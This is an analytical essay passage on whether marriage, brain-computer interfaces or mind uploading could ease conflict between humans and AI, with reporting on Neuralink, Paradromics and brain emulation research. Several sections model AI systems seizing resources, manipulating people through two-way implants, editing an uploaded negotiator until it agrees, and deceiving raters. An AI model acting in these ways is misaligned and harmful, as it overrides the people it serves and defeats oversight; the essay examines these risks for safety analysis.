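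Property rules probably matter more than marriage rules for a settlement between humans and AI. Keeping AI systems from accumulating wealth could slow their rise and so leave more room for a bargain. But a court can't punish an AI system by taking its property if it isn't allowed to own any. Alexander and Caviola cite the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them to account.

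That argument works only while courts can enforce their judgments. Alexander and Caviola acknowledge that an AI system could use its rights to gather power at people's expense, but add that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without any rights. An exclusion law would do little to restrain such a system, and property rights might not restrain it any better.

### How far does the comparison with *Loving v. Virginia* go?

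The marriage clauses resemble older American laws that kept racial groups apart. In June 1958 Mildred Jeter, who was of Black and Native American descent, married Richard Loving, who was white, in Washington, DC. After they returned to Virginia, police arrested them at home. They pleaded guilty in 1959, and the judge suspended their one-year prison sentences on condition that they leave the state and not return together for 25 years.

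In 1967 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the Lovings' convictions in *Loving v. Virginia*, which ended the bans on interracial marriage that 16 states still had. The court noted that Virginia prohibited only interracial marriages involving white people, and concluded that the aim was to maintain white supremacy.

Some of the reasoning against AI marriage resembles the reasoning against interracial marriage. The judge in Virginia wrote that God had placed the races on separate continents because he did not intend them to mix, and sponsors in Ohio and Missouri also argue from what God intended. Virginia's law voided interracial marriages without court proceedings, and Ohio's bill would void any attempt to marry an AI. Claggett says he aims to keep one group supreme in law. Manchu rulers and the Nazi government, through the Nuremberg Laws, also used marriage rules to maintain a boundary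 that mattered to those in power.

The comparison with intermarriage fails on consent. Mildred and Richard Loving were adults who had chosen each other, and either could have refused. An AI companion's "yes" comes from a system a company trained to please its customers, and another copy may give a stranger the same answer. Nobody has shown that such a system understands marriage or could decline it for reasons of its own. A law that refuses to recognize marriage to an AI therefore doesn't override a choice two people made, as the ban on the Lovings' marriage did.

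The human partner also loses much less than the Lovings did. Virginia threatened the Lovings with prison and drove them from their home. Ohio's bill contains no criminal penalty for holding a wedding with a chatbot or living as if married to one.

Repealing a ban on marrying an AI would also have very different effects from repealing the bans on interracial marriage. The Lovings already had three children and families on both sides before the Supreme Court ruled, so the ban harmed family ties that already existed. The share of new American marriages that crossed racial or ethnic lines then rose from 3 per cent in 1967 to 17 per cent in 2015, although changing attitudes and immigration also contributed. Legal recognition would not give an AI companion children or in-laws, and the company that runs it could still retire it.

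The comparison would be much stronger if AI systems developed stable wishes of their own and could refuse a partner without a developer or user overruling them. A ban on marriage might then block a real choice by both partners. Under Ohio's bill, such a system would still count as nonsentient "for all purposes", whatever the evidence.

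## Would joining brains to AI remove the boundary?

Even happily married partners remain two people who can fall out. Some of the people building AI want a closer union, in which a brain-computer interface would link a person to an AI system so tightly that the two became one mind. This device, placed in the brain, connects it to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. If the plan worked, the boundary between humans and AI could disappear within one lifetime, compared with four generations for the boundary between the Normans and the English.

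### What the advocates promise

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, an American maker of brain implants, in 2016. At a presentation in July 2019, he argued that AI would leave people behind even if it were benign, but that a fast enough interface would let them "go along for the ride". A year later he gave "If you can't beat em, join em" as the company's mission statement.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in the blog post *The Merge* (2017) that two species will clash if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He called merging "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.

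The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that there would eventually be no distinction between human and machine, and he still expects this by about 2045. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. Subsense is still experimenting on mice. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain.

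These promises combine three claims: that people will keep up with AI, that AI will take on human aims, and that no separate party will be left to fight. Any one of them could be true without the others.

If joining their brains to AI let people keep up with it, the commitment problem would ease. Even partial success would help, because a smaller shift in power leaves more room for a peaceful deal. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

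But equal strength doesn't guarantee peace, as centuries of war between Europe's monarchs showed. If AI took on human aims, people would have much less to fear from its growing strength and might not need to keep up. The boldest claim is that no separate party would be left, which would make a settlement unnecessary. Altman argues for this but overlooks how often members of one species fight each other. People with AI in their heads could still go to war over land or electricity.

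### What interfaces can do in late 2026

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. The journalist Ashlee Vance describes the operation in a *LIFE* magazine story also called *The Merge*. A surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

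Neuralink had 21 users in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration let the company start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists studies of device control and speech, and a planned one on restoring vision, all for people with serious disabilities.

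Other teams have been implanting interfaces since the 1990s, but in very few people. The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026) cites one count of 67 people in 28 long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and a broader count of 214 patients. More than 244,000 people have had deep brain stimulation, according to Jha, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust*, so surgeons can evidently implant electrodes on a large scale. These electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain to relieve conditions such as Parkinson's disease, but the pulses don't carry thoughts.

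Researchers usually measure the speed of an interface in bits per second. A choice between two equally likely options conveys one bit, and a choice among about a thousand conveys ten. The table compares some recent results with what people can do without an implant.

| Who or what | Task | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Three people with paralysis, 2017 | Typing through an implant | 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second |
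| Neuralink participant, 2026 | Choosing targets with a cursor | 11.32 bits per second |
| Able-bodied people | Using a mouse | 8 to 10 bits per second |
| Able-bodied people | Speech, counted as text | About 40 bits per second |
| Sheep with a Paradromics implant | Hearing tones | Over 200 bits per second |

The 2017 figures come from Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, and the range for a computer mouse comes from Tesla North. SecurityLab, a Russian technology news site, reported Neuralink's record in October 2026 and warned that laboratories set different tasks and score them differently. At 11.32 bits per second, a person could pick the right square from a grid of a thousand slightly more than once a second. That is about as fast as using a good computer mouse, and an excellent result for someone who cannot move their hands.

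Paradromics, an American rival of Neuralink, played tones to the sheep and worked out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. The result, which the company published in *Think Fast*, shows how much information the hardware can carry. The sheep appear to be far ahead, but they were not expressing anything. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first human participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used the implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone.

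The best evidence from daily life comes from a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports that he communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, a little over a third of the speed of ordinary conversation.

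Altman's own company in this field, Merge Labs, has produced much less so far. It raised $252 million in January 2026 but was still at an early research stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* put its value at roughly $850 million. OpenAI is an investor, and its *Investing in Merge Labs* gives Merge Labs' long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Merge Labs hopes to reach much higher data rates by combining biology, devices and AI, without the surgery that Neuralink requires.

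Others are also trying to avoid surgery. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes a system that used recordings from a brain scanner to work out what nine volunteers were typing. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from the start-up Aleph, argues that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. That is enough to control a cursor, but thoughts are spread across the whole brain. Aleph is therefore developing ultrasound that works through the skull to image blood flow in the brain.

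Better hardware alone may not let people keep up with AI. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, runs at about 10 bits per second. They predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about the same rate and suggested that he could use a telephone instead. The table's figure for speech is somewhat higher, but under either estimate, much of the limit is in the brain.

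The brain already receives information faster than it can make sense of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that each eye sends the brain almost 10 million bits per second. An implant in the motor cortex doesn't help the brain interpret those signals any faster.

### The shrinking share

Suppose engineers overcome these limits and join a brain to a machine that thinks alongside it. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued in *The Artilect War* (2005) that the result would soon be human in name only, since a speck of advanced computing matter could far outperform the brain it was attached to. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposals for dealing with very capable AI, discusses this objection and notes that even Kurzweil expected such links to let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra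 decades.

If the brain and the machine part start out equal and only the machine part improves, the brain's share of the whole is 1/(1 + 2ᵏ) after the machine part has doubled k times.

| Doublings of the machine part | Brain's share of the combined processing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% |

If the machine part starts out as powerful as the brain, then after ten doublings it is 1,024 times as powerful as it was and the brain supplies 1/1,025 of the whole. At one doubling a year, that would take a decade. Improving the brain would help little, because doubling its power would offset only one of those doublings. Starting with a weaker machine part would only delay the problem. If it had a thousandth of the brain's power, it would match the brain after about ten doublings and reduce the brain's share to about 0.1 per cent after another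 ten.

The Normans were a minority in England and were eventually absorbed into the English population. The brain would likewise be the smaller part of a joined mind, so a merger might leave AI largely as it was and turn the human into a small part of it.

### Can a small part steer a large one?

Advocates can reply that a brain supplying only 0.1 per cent of a combined mind's processing could still control that mind if it set the goals. The hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and sleep, makes up about 0.3 per cent of the human brain by weight, yet people devote much of their intelligence to getting food and rest. Musk describes the cortex, where most reasoning happens, as working largely to satisfy the brain's older emotional parts, and hopes that a digital layer would serve both.

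The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the large part takes its goals from the small one. The hypothalamus and the cortex evolved together in animals that died if they ignored hunger. Engineers would have to build the same dependence into the machine part and preserve it through every upgrade. That is the problem of aligning AI with human aims, which researchers have not solved. If they did, an AI would presumably serve a person's goals just as well through a keyboard.

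The person would also have to convey their goals to the machine part through a slow connection. At 11.32 bits per second, a person could answer at most about 11 yes-or-no questions a second. If the machine part made a million decisions a second, it could refer about one in 90,000 to the person and would have to infer their wishes for the rest. The person would then judge the results largely from the machine part's own reports.

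Competition would make this arrangement harder to maintain. A joined mind that waited for input from its brain would act more slowly than an AI system alone. In a war or a fast-moving market, people might feel forced to let the machine part make more and more decisions alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise a similar worry about competitive pressure on enhanced minds.

They also suggest a safer design, in which the added part uses the brain's basic architecture and gradually integrates with it. A person extended this way might keep roughly human values, whereas a link to software very unlike a brain could produce values that ordinary people would not share. But the safer design might make it harder to keep up with other AI systems, because the more closely the addition imitates a brain, the less it can use whatever makes those systems faster and more capable.

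### Influence in both directions

A link that lets a person direct an AI may also let the AI influence the person. Today's implants mainly record brain activity, but their software already interprets the signals. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings, which helped some users cut calibration from ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week. According to SecurityLab, the company has also demonstrated a mode in which the software predicts the user's intended target and moves the cursor straight to it.

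A user can tell when the machine guesses wrong about where to move a cursor because they know where they wanted it to go. If the machine had helped form that intention, they would have nothing independent to check the guess against.

Even a device with no intelligence can change what someone wants. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man in his sixties with severe Parkinson's disease. With his deep brain stimulator on, he could move, but he became manic and ran up debts. His judgement returned when it was off, but he was bedridden. The doctors let him choose while it was off, and he decided to keep the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital. The stimulator had no aims, but an AI that did, and that could send signals to the brain as well as read them, might learn which signals made its partner agree with it.

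People might not experience such influence as coming from outside. *Consent in flux* (2026) argues that when users come to feel that an interface is part of their body, this can undermine their informed consent.

Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, came to feel at one with an experimental implant that warned her of seizures. When its maker ran out of money, she and her husband offered to buy the device, but she had to have it removed. She felt she had lost part of herself, although the implant had legally remained someone else's product. Users of the chatbot GPT-4o faced a similar loss, though without surgery.

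An interface built by a trustworthy company around an AI with good aims might avoid these dangers. But the proposal is meant to protect people if AI has different aims, and in that case a direct connection to their brains would be a serious weakness.

### What would count as merging?

Advocates of merging humans with AI rarely define "merge". In 2017 Altman thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds shape how they feel. He wrote that it could continue through electrodes in the brain, or through everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. In June 2025 he added that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports. But in May 2026, according to The Nation (2026), he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", which sounds like keeping humans and machines distinct.

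Critics have had to guess which version of the merge to answer. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, doubted that it had started and observed that Altman's account assumed the machines would want to bring people with them. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* treats the merge as a complete transformation and objects that it would mean human extinction.

The meaning matters because most kinds of merger would leave a separate AI in existence.

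| What "merging" could mean | Does it exist in 2026? | Would a separate AI remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on AI through a phone | Yes | Yes |
| An implant that turns brain signals into commands | In small trials | Yes |
| A two-way link to an AI that can also run without the person | No | Yes |
| An artificial extension that works like brain tissue and becomes part of the brain | No | Not inside that person |

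Only the last kind removes the boundary, and it does so one person at a time. Other AI systems would keep running in data centres, and many people would presumably not merge. The third kind might add to the danger, because the AI could survive the end of a partnership that the person might not survive.

Merging would also have to be easy enough for many people to do it, as passing for a member of the other group must be in Caselli and Coleman's model. People would have to pay for an implant and give up whatever the merger changed in them. Once merged, they would also have to receive full shares of the group's resources. An AI coalition that controlled those resources would have little reason to grant a full share to everyone whose implant let them move a cursor by thought.

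### Interfaces as an aid to alignment

The best case for interfaces is that people could use them to tell AI systems what they want without merging with them into one mind, much as a go-between carries information between two groups that remain separate. People now train AI systems largely by writing examples and rating answers. These methods miss much of what people care about, and people often cannot explain why something seems wrong to them.

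Brain signals might supply some of what is missing. *Consent in flux* distinguishes active interfaces, which require the user to perform a mental task, from passive ones, which record brain activity without deliberate effort from the user. In 2017, researchers at MIT and Boston University used a passive signal to correct a robot that was sorting objects into two bins. A volunteer wearing an electrode cap watched the robot and did not have to press a button or speak. When the robot chose the wrong bin, the volunteer's brain produced a characteristic response to the error, which the system could use to change the robot's choice.

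Patrick Mineault and colleagues discuss more ambitious possibilities in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), including training AI systems on brain recordings so that they represent the world more as people do. Such a system might make fewer mistakes that people wouldn't make in situations its developers hadn't foreseen. Musk has argued that faster output from human brains would help align AI with the collective will of humanity. If an AI were manipulating someone, a passive brain interface might even alert that person's doctor or family.

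This use avoids several of the earlier objections. The brain doesn't have to match the AI's processing power, and a device that only reads signals cannot stimulate anyone into agreement. It could also help before most people have implants, because recordings from a few thousand volunteers might improve systems that everyone uses.

Training AI on brain recordings would still leave hard problems. A brain's immediate reaction may differ from what its owner would approve of after thinking it over, and fear or prejudice would show up as clearly as good judgement. An AI rewarded for producing approving brain signals might learn to please or deceive people instead of helping them, as an AI rewarded for good ratings can. The recordings would also be extremely private.

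The timing is also discouraging. Neuralink took almost three years to go from its first patient to just over 30, while AI systems went from answering questions to doing a day's skilled programming. Interfaces that don't need surgery could spread faster, but they currently provide less detail. Brain interfaces may well help with alignment eventually, but it would be risky for AI developers to rely on them arriving in time.

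### Would the same person survive?

A person who merged with AI might not survive, even if the merger worked as intended. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether someone who replaces or enhances enough of their brain continues to exist. If not, they have died, and a more capable being with their memories has taken their place.

Kurzweil thinks of a person as a pattern that can continue while its material changes, like the shape of a current in a stream. On this view, someone could swap neurons for chips and survive as long as the pattern did. Schneider replies that the purpose of a radical enhancement is to change the pattern. Supporters of the view therefore need to say which changes a person can survive, and Schneider finds that they have no good way to draw the line. In the table of doublings, the brain's share falls from a half to a third and eventually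 to a thousandth, with no step at which a person clearly ends.

Schneider finds further reasons for doubt in other theories of identity. If a person is a particular living brain, replacing most of it kills them, however well the replacement works. We also don't know whether chips can support consciousness. If they can't, someone who replaced the parts of their brain responsible for consciousness would stop experiencing anything, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

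People survive great changes. A woman of fifty has very different abilities and beliefs from those she had at five, yet few would say that the child died. Gradual enhancement may be no more threatening than growing up. Schneider doesn't claim to have settled the question and recommends humility about it, which in practice means being slow to make irreversible changes.

An experiment might also fail to settle whether a person survives merging with an AI. The resulting mind would remember agreeing to the merger and would report that it had survived, even if the original person had not.

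## Could uploaded human minds link the two sides?

Uploading someone means running a working copy of their brain on a computer, which neuroscientists call whole-brain emulation. It would go further than any implant, because the person would keep no living tissue. The copy, also called an upload, might work beside AI systems in a data centre and still remember its mother's birthday. Unlike any AI companion, it would have both a human family and a life among AIs.

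### How uploading would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the process of brain emulation. Researchers record living neurons to learn how each type responds to the signals it receives. After death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Researchers then write equations for each neuron, use the recordings to set the numbers in them, and run the whole model with a real or virtual body that supplies sights and sounds.

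Mapping the brain destroys it, so a volunteer would have to die first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that a detailed scan of a living brain would run into physical limits because light scatters in deep tissue and MRI is far too coarse.

A computer model could also imitate a person without being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation would work the way the brain did, so it would either recall the event or report that it couldn't. A chatbot that imitates a dead man might comfort his daughter, but it could draw only on what he had written about his love for her.

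### From flies to people

Researchers have mapped whole brains only in very small animals. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The fly map count comes from WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed map | What researchers have simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
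| Roundworm | 300 in the body | The whole nervous system, in several worms | Basic crawling, without learning |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Brain and nerve cord, 166,700 neurons | The whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | Parts of the brain, such as 230,000 neurons in and around a piece of visual cortex |
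| Human | 86 billion in the brain | One cubic millimetre, about 16,000 cells | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

The human sample is about 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and its first release included only 104 cells that people had fully checked. A team at Fudan University in China ran the human simulation in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. It ran at 1/120 of normal speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain and included only a tenth to a fifth of the real number of connections. They showed that computers can handle that many neurons but did not reproduce that person's mind.

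In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Its chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation and wants agreed tests for such claims. The company's account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited result. A model of the fly's brain determined when it turned, groomed or ate, but separate software trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The model could not learn, and it largely left out hormones and internal states such as hunger.

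Two weeks later, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a virtual fly's body, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike walking is therefore weak evidence that a fly's brain is controlling the body. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation had advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another of Eon's advisers, reposted Hayworth's criticism.

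The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. If the model learns only to match the data, it will be an imitation in the same sense as the diary chatbot.

### Will AI get there first?

Schons optimistically estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. AI has already cut the human labour of checking neuron maps about 80-fold. Schons expects it to help less with the physical work, because chemicals take time to soak into tissue.

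Other forecasts are later. On Metaculus, 173 forecasters' combined estimate of when a human brain will first be successfully emulated in full was November 2073. The forecast on a separate Metaculus question was a 1 per cent chance that human brain emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence.

AI systems can already do a day's skilled programming, but nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm whose nervous system was first mapped 40 years ago. The LessWrong post predicts that AI will match people at most mental work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It estimates that if such an AI appeared tomorrow and worked on uploading, the first human emulation would still take about a year or more, because someone would have to test the method on mice and then scan a person. These figures are rough, and the author worked out some of them with an AI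 model's help. But in the example of the shared province, one year was long enough for power to shift and for the older group to attack.

The first human emulation may also be a generic human mind rather than a copy of a particular person. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains to make it. Such a mind might care about people in general, but it would have no family to worry about and no old friends to vouch for it. To serve as a tie, an upload would have to copy a particular person, which Schons considers more speculative.

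### Why both sides might listen to an upload

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of a society of uploads, or "ems". The book assumes ems arrive before any other AI can do most human jobs. In its scenario, employers make vast numbers of copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people. The copies do nearly all the work, the economy doubles every month or so, and ordinary humans live on their investments.

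Hanson expects the ems to leave most of this human wealth alone. They would depend on the same laws and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, so seizing the humans' savings would endanger their own. Workers today could likewise outvote or overpower pensioners but rarely try to rob them.

Family ties could add to this restraint. An uploaded engineer with a living sister would lose something if a war cut off her city's electricity. The engineer would also share many interests with AI systems, since both would need chips and power and both could be deleted. A court might also rule that the laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems cover uploads, however human their memories were.

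An uploaded engineer might side with AI systems in a dispute over the rights of digital minds, and with humans in a dispute over farmland. This is the divided loyalty that Gluckman described. Human attachment to an AI companion restrains only the human side, but uploads who feared losing human friends and family could restrain the digital side too.

Uploads would need a say in what the AI side did. Most AI systems would still have no human relatives, so the uploads would have to persuade or outvote them. A few uploads who helped make decisions could have more influence than a million who only rented server space, just as a few hundred royal relatives were enough to affect war and peace in Europe.

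Bostrom also considers uploads in *Superintelligence*. Their main attraction is that they might inherit human motives, and people have long experience of how humans behave. But Bostrom points out that uploads might build a more powerful AI, in which case humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Research on emulation could also produce brain-like AI before it produced an uploaded person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly argues that partial emulations, developed on the way to a complete one, would give AI developers dangerous new abilities.

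### Would the loyalty last?

Uploads might not stay attached to the people they left behind. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical for ems, an upload that spoke to its sister once a week would experience 19 years between calls. Bostrom likewise thought very fast minds might interact mainly with each other. The LessWrong post expects early uploads to run at no more than about five times human speed, so the wait would be at most about five weeks at first and would grow as the technology improved.

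Copying raises a different difficulty. Suppose a married woman uploads herself and her employer makes a thousand copies. All of them remember her husband, but he can't be married to a thousand people. One copy might keep up the marriage while the others worked and only remembered it.

Employers could also weaken family loyalty unintentionally, without editing anyone, by copying some versions of a worker more than others. An engineer might exist in two versions, one who takes time off to see her family and one who doesn't. If the two start out equal in number and each round of copying raises the ratio of the second to the first by 10 per cent, the second will outnumber the first by almost ten to one after 24 rounds.

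Whoever ran the computer could easily edit an upload, though the effects might be hard to predict. The LessWrong post notes that drugs, hormones and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel, through chemistry that current brain models mostly omit. A mistake in modelling that chemistry could produce someone recognisable but with a different personality. Bostrom discusses making such changes deliberately, with the digital equivalent of drugs. An AI system could run an upload of a human negotiator through the same meeting a thousand times, alter it slightly each time, and send home the version that accepted its terms.

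Copying might sometimes help people trust an upload. Each side could keep an identical copy of an envoy and ask both copies the same questions. If the answers differed sharply, the two sides would know that at least one copy had changed. But ordinary experience would also make the copies differ over time, so this check would work best for short missions.

Even an unedited upload would outlive its parents, siblings and friends, and its ties to living people would shrink as they died, much as a death could end the link between two royal houses. Marriages between Normans and English, by contrast, produced children who belonged to both peoples, so the ties multiplied with each generation. New uploads could replace some of the lost ties, but only if living people kept choosing to be uploaded.

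### Would AI systems accept uploads?

The LessWrong post estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 advanced GPUs, mainly to hold several petabytes of data about its synapses, the connections between neurons. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An AI coalition dividing up computing power would therefore have to give an upload far more than it gave each AI member.

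An upload would also be easy to identify. It might pass as an AI system in a written conversation, but anyone who inspected the hardware would see an unusually large program whose activity resembled a brain's. Developers might compress the upload into a smaller, faster program, but according to the post, that version probably would not think and change as the person would over months or years.

A go-between doesn't have to pass as a member of either side. The Nuer leopard-skin chief was useful partly because everyone knew who he was, but both sides had to want a settlement and respect his role. AI systems might have little use for a human interpreter, since they have learned about people from vast amounts of human writing and can ask living people questions.

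The uploads' position could be even weaker if AI became much stronger than people before uploading worked. AI systems would then probably do the scanning, own the computers and decide whom to admit. Families on Earth would have relatives to lose, while the AI systems holding those relatives might have none of their own at risk. The uploads would be more like hostages than in-laws, and people would have to bargain more cautiously for their sake.

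A well-meaning AI might offer uploading as a gift and treat everyone who accepted it fairly. Its good intentions would then have secured peace before anyone was uploaded. The uploads could still be useful later if they were able to object when the AI's aims began to drift.

Some people hope to develop uploading before human-level AI. *Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this would avoid the problem of aligning AI altogether. A commenter replied that neither uploading nor good brain extensions were likely to come first. An international halt to AI development could give uploading time to catch up, but the LessWrong post gives a guess of only about 1 per cent for the chance that countries agree to such a halt and uploads also turn out to be useful for safety.

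### Who could afford to merge?

Every form of merger would lower the cost of passing from one group to the other in Caselli and Coleman's model, but the forms differ in what a person would give up and what could still identify them.

| Form of merger | What the person gives up | What could still identify them |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way implant linked to an AI | Some independence, and the risks of surgery | A living body and a slow biological brain |
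| Artificial extension of the brain | Possibly their old personality | Whatever living tissue remains |
| Upload | Their body and biological brain | The size and structure of the program, and records of the scan |

Even the lower passing cost may be too high to protect anyone. In the earlier example, with a passing cost of 0.8, some people joined the stronger group, but it still seized the resource, and those who joined ended up no better off than those who stayed behind.

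That last result assumes that everyone in the weaker group has the same income and faces the same cost, which fits merger poorly. Caselli and Coleman mention that passing could also have a fixed price, but leave it out because it doesn't change their general results. For merger, a fixed price could determine who can afford to join. On the LessWrong post's figures, scanning one brain within a year would cost about $4 billion even with well-optimised equipment, and running the upload would cost about $350 million a year.

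Suppose AI systems are the stronger group and make up 40 per cent of the population, with the other numbers as before. A third of the humans can merge cheaply and the rest cannot. The table shows each member's income if the AI side seizes the resource and accepts everyone who merges as a full member.

| | Peace | Seizure, if merging costs 0.2 | Seizure, if merging costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
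| Person who can merge | 1.5 | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| Person who cannot merge | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The AI side gains by seizing the resource whether merging costs 0.2 or 0.1. The people who can merge lose almost nothing at 0.2, and at 0.1 they end up richer than they were in peace. These numbers are invented, but the incentive is plausible. The richest people and the best engineers would be among the most useful in resisting a takeover, and they might also be the first who could afford to merge.

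In this example, merger would deter the AI side only if at least seven in twelve humans could merge cheaply. A programme meant to protect humanity would therefore have to reach most people before AI systems were strong enough to seize anything. If it began with a few thousand wealthy customers and spread slowly, it could leave everyone else less protected in the meantime.

These figures also depend on the AI side keeping its promise to treat merged people as full members. It could instead redraw the boundary to exclude anyone whose mind had begun in a human body, as the English colonists redrew theirs when Africans became Christians.

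### Caught between two sides

If only some people merged, this could add a division between merged and unmerged people. It would probably coincide with the divisions between rich and poor people and between countries with and without large data centres. Divisions that coincide in this way are reinforcing cleavages, which Gubler and Selway associate with civil war.

At first, family ties and friendships would cut across this new division. Almost everyone who merged would have parents, siblings or friends who had not, and some of them would plead for the other side. Uploads may be most useful as go-betweens during this early period, although they would also be fewest and most expensive to run then.

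In a crisis, both sides might distrust uploads and people with implants. A human government would have good reason to keep military secrets from an upload that ran on an AI system's computers, or from an official whose implant was linked to an AI system. AI systems could suspect the same people of reporting to human relatives. Mixed families in Bosnia faced similar suspicion, and many could find no neutral place to live.

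An upload would be even more exposed, because whoever seized the computer it ran on could copy the upload, search its memories and question the copies for as long as they liked. The danger would be smaller if uploads ran on hardware that both sides could inspect and neither could alter alone. People and AI systems would have to agree to this before either side was strong enough to take the hardware by force.
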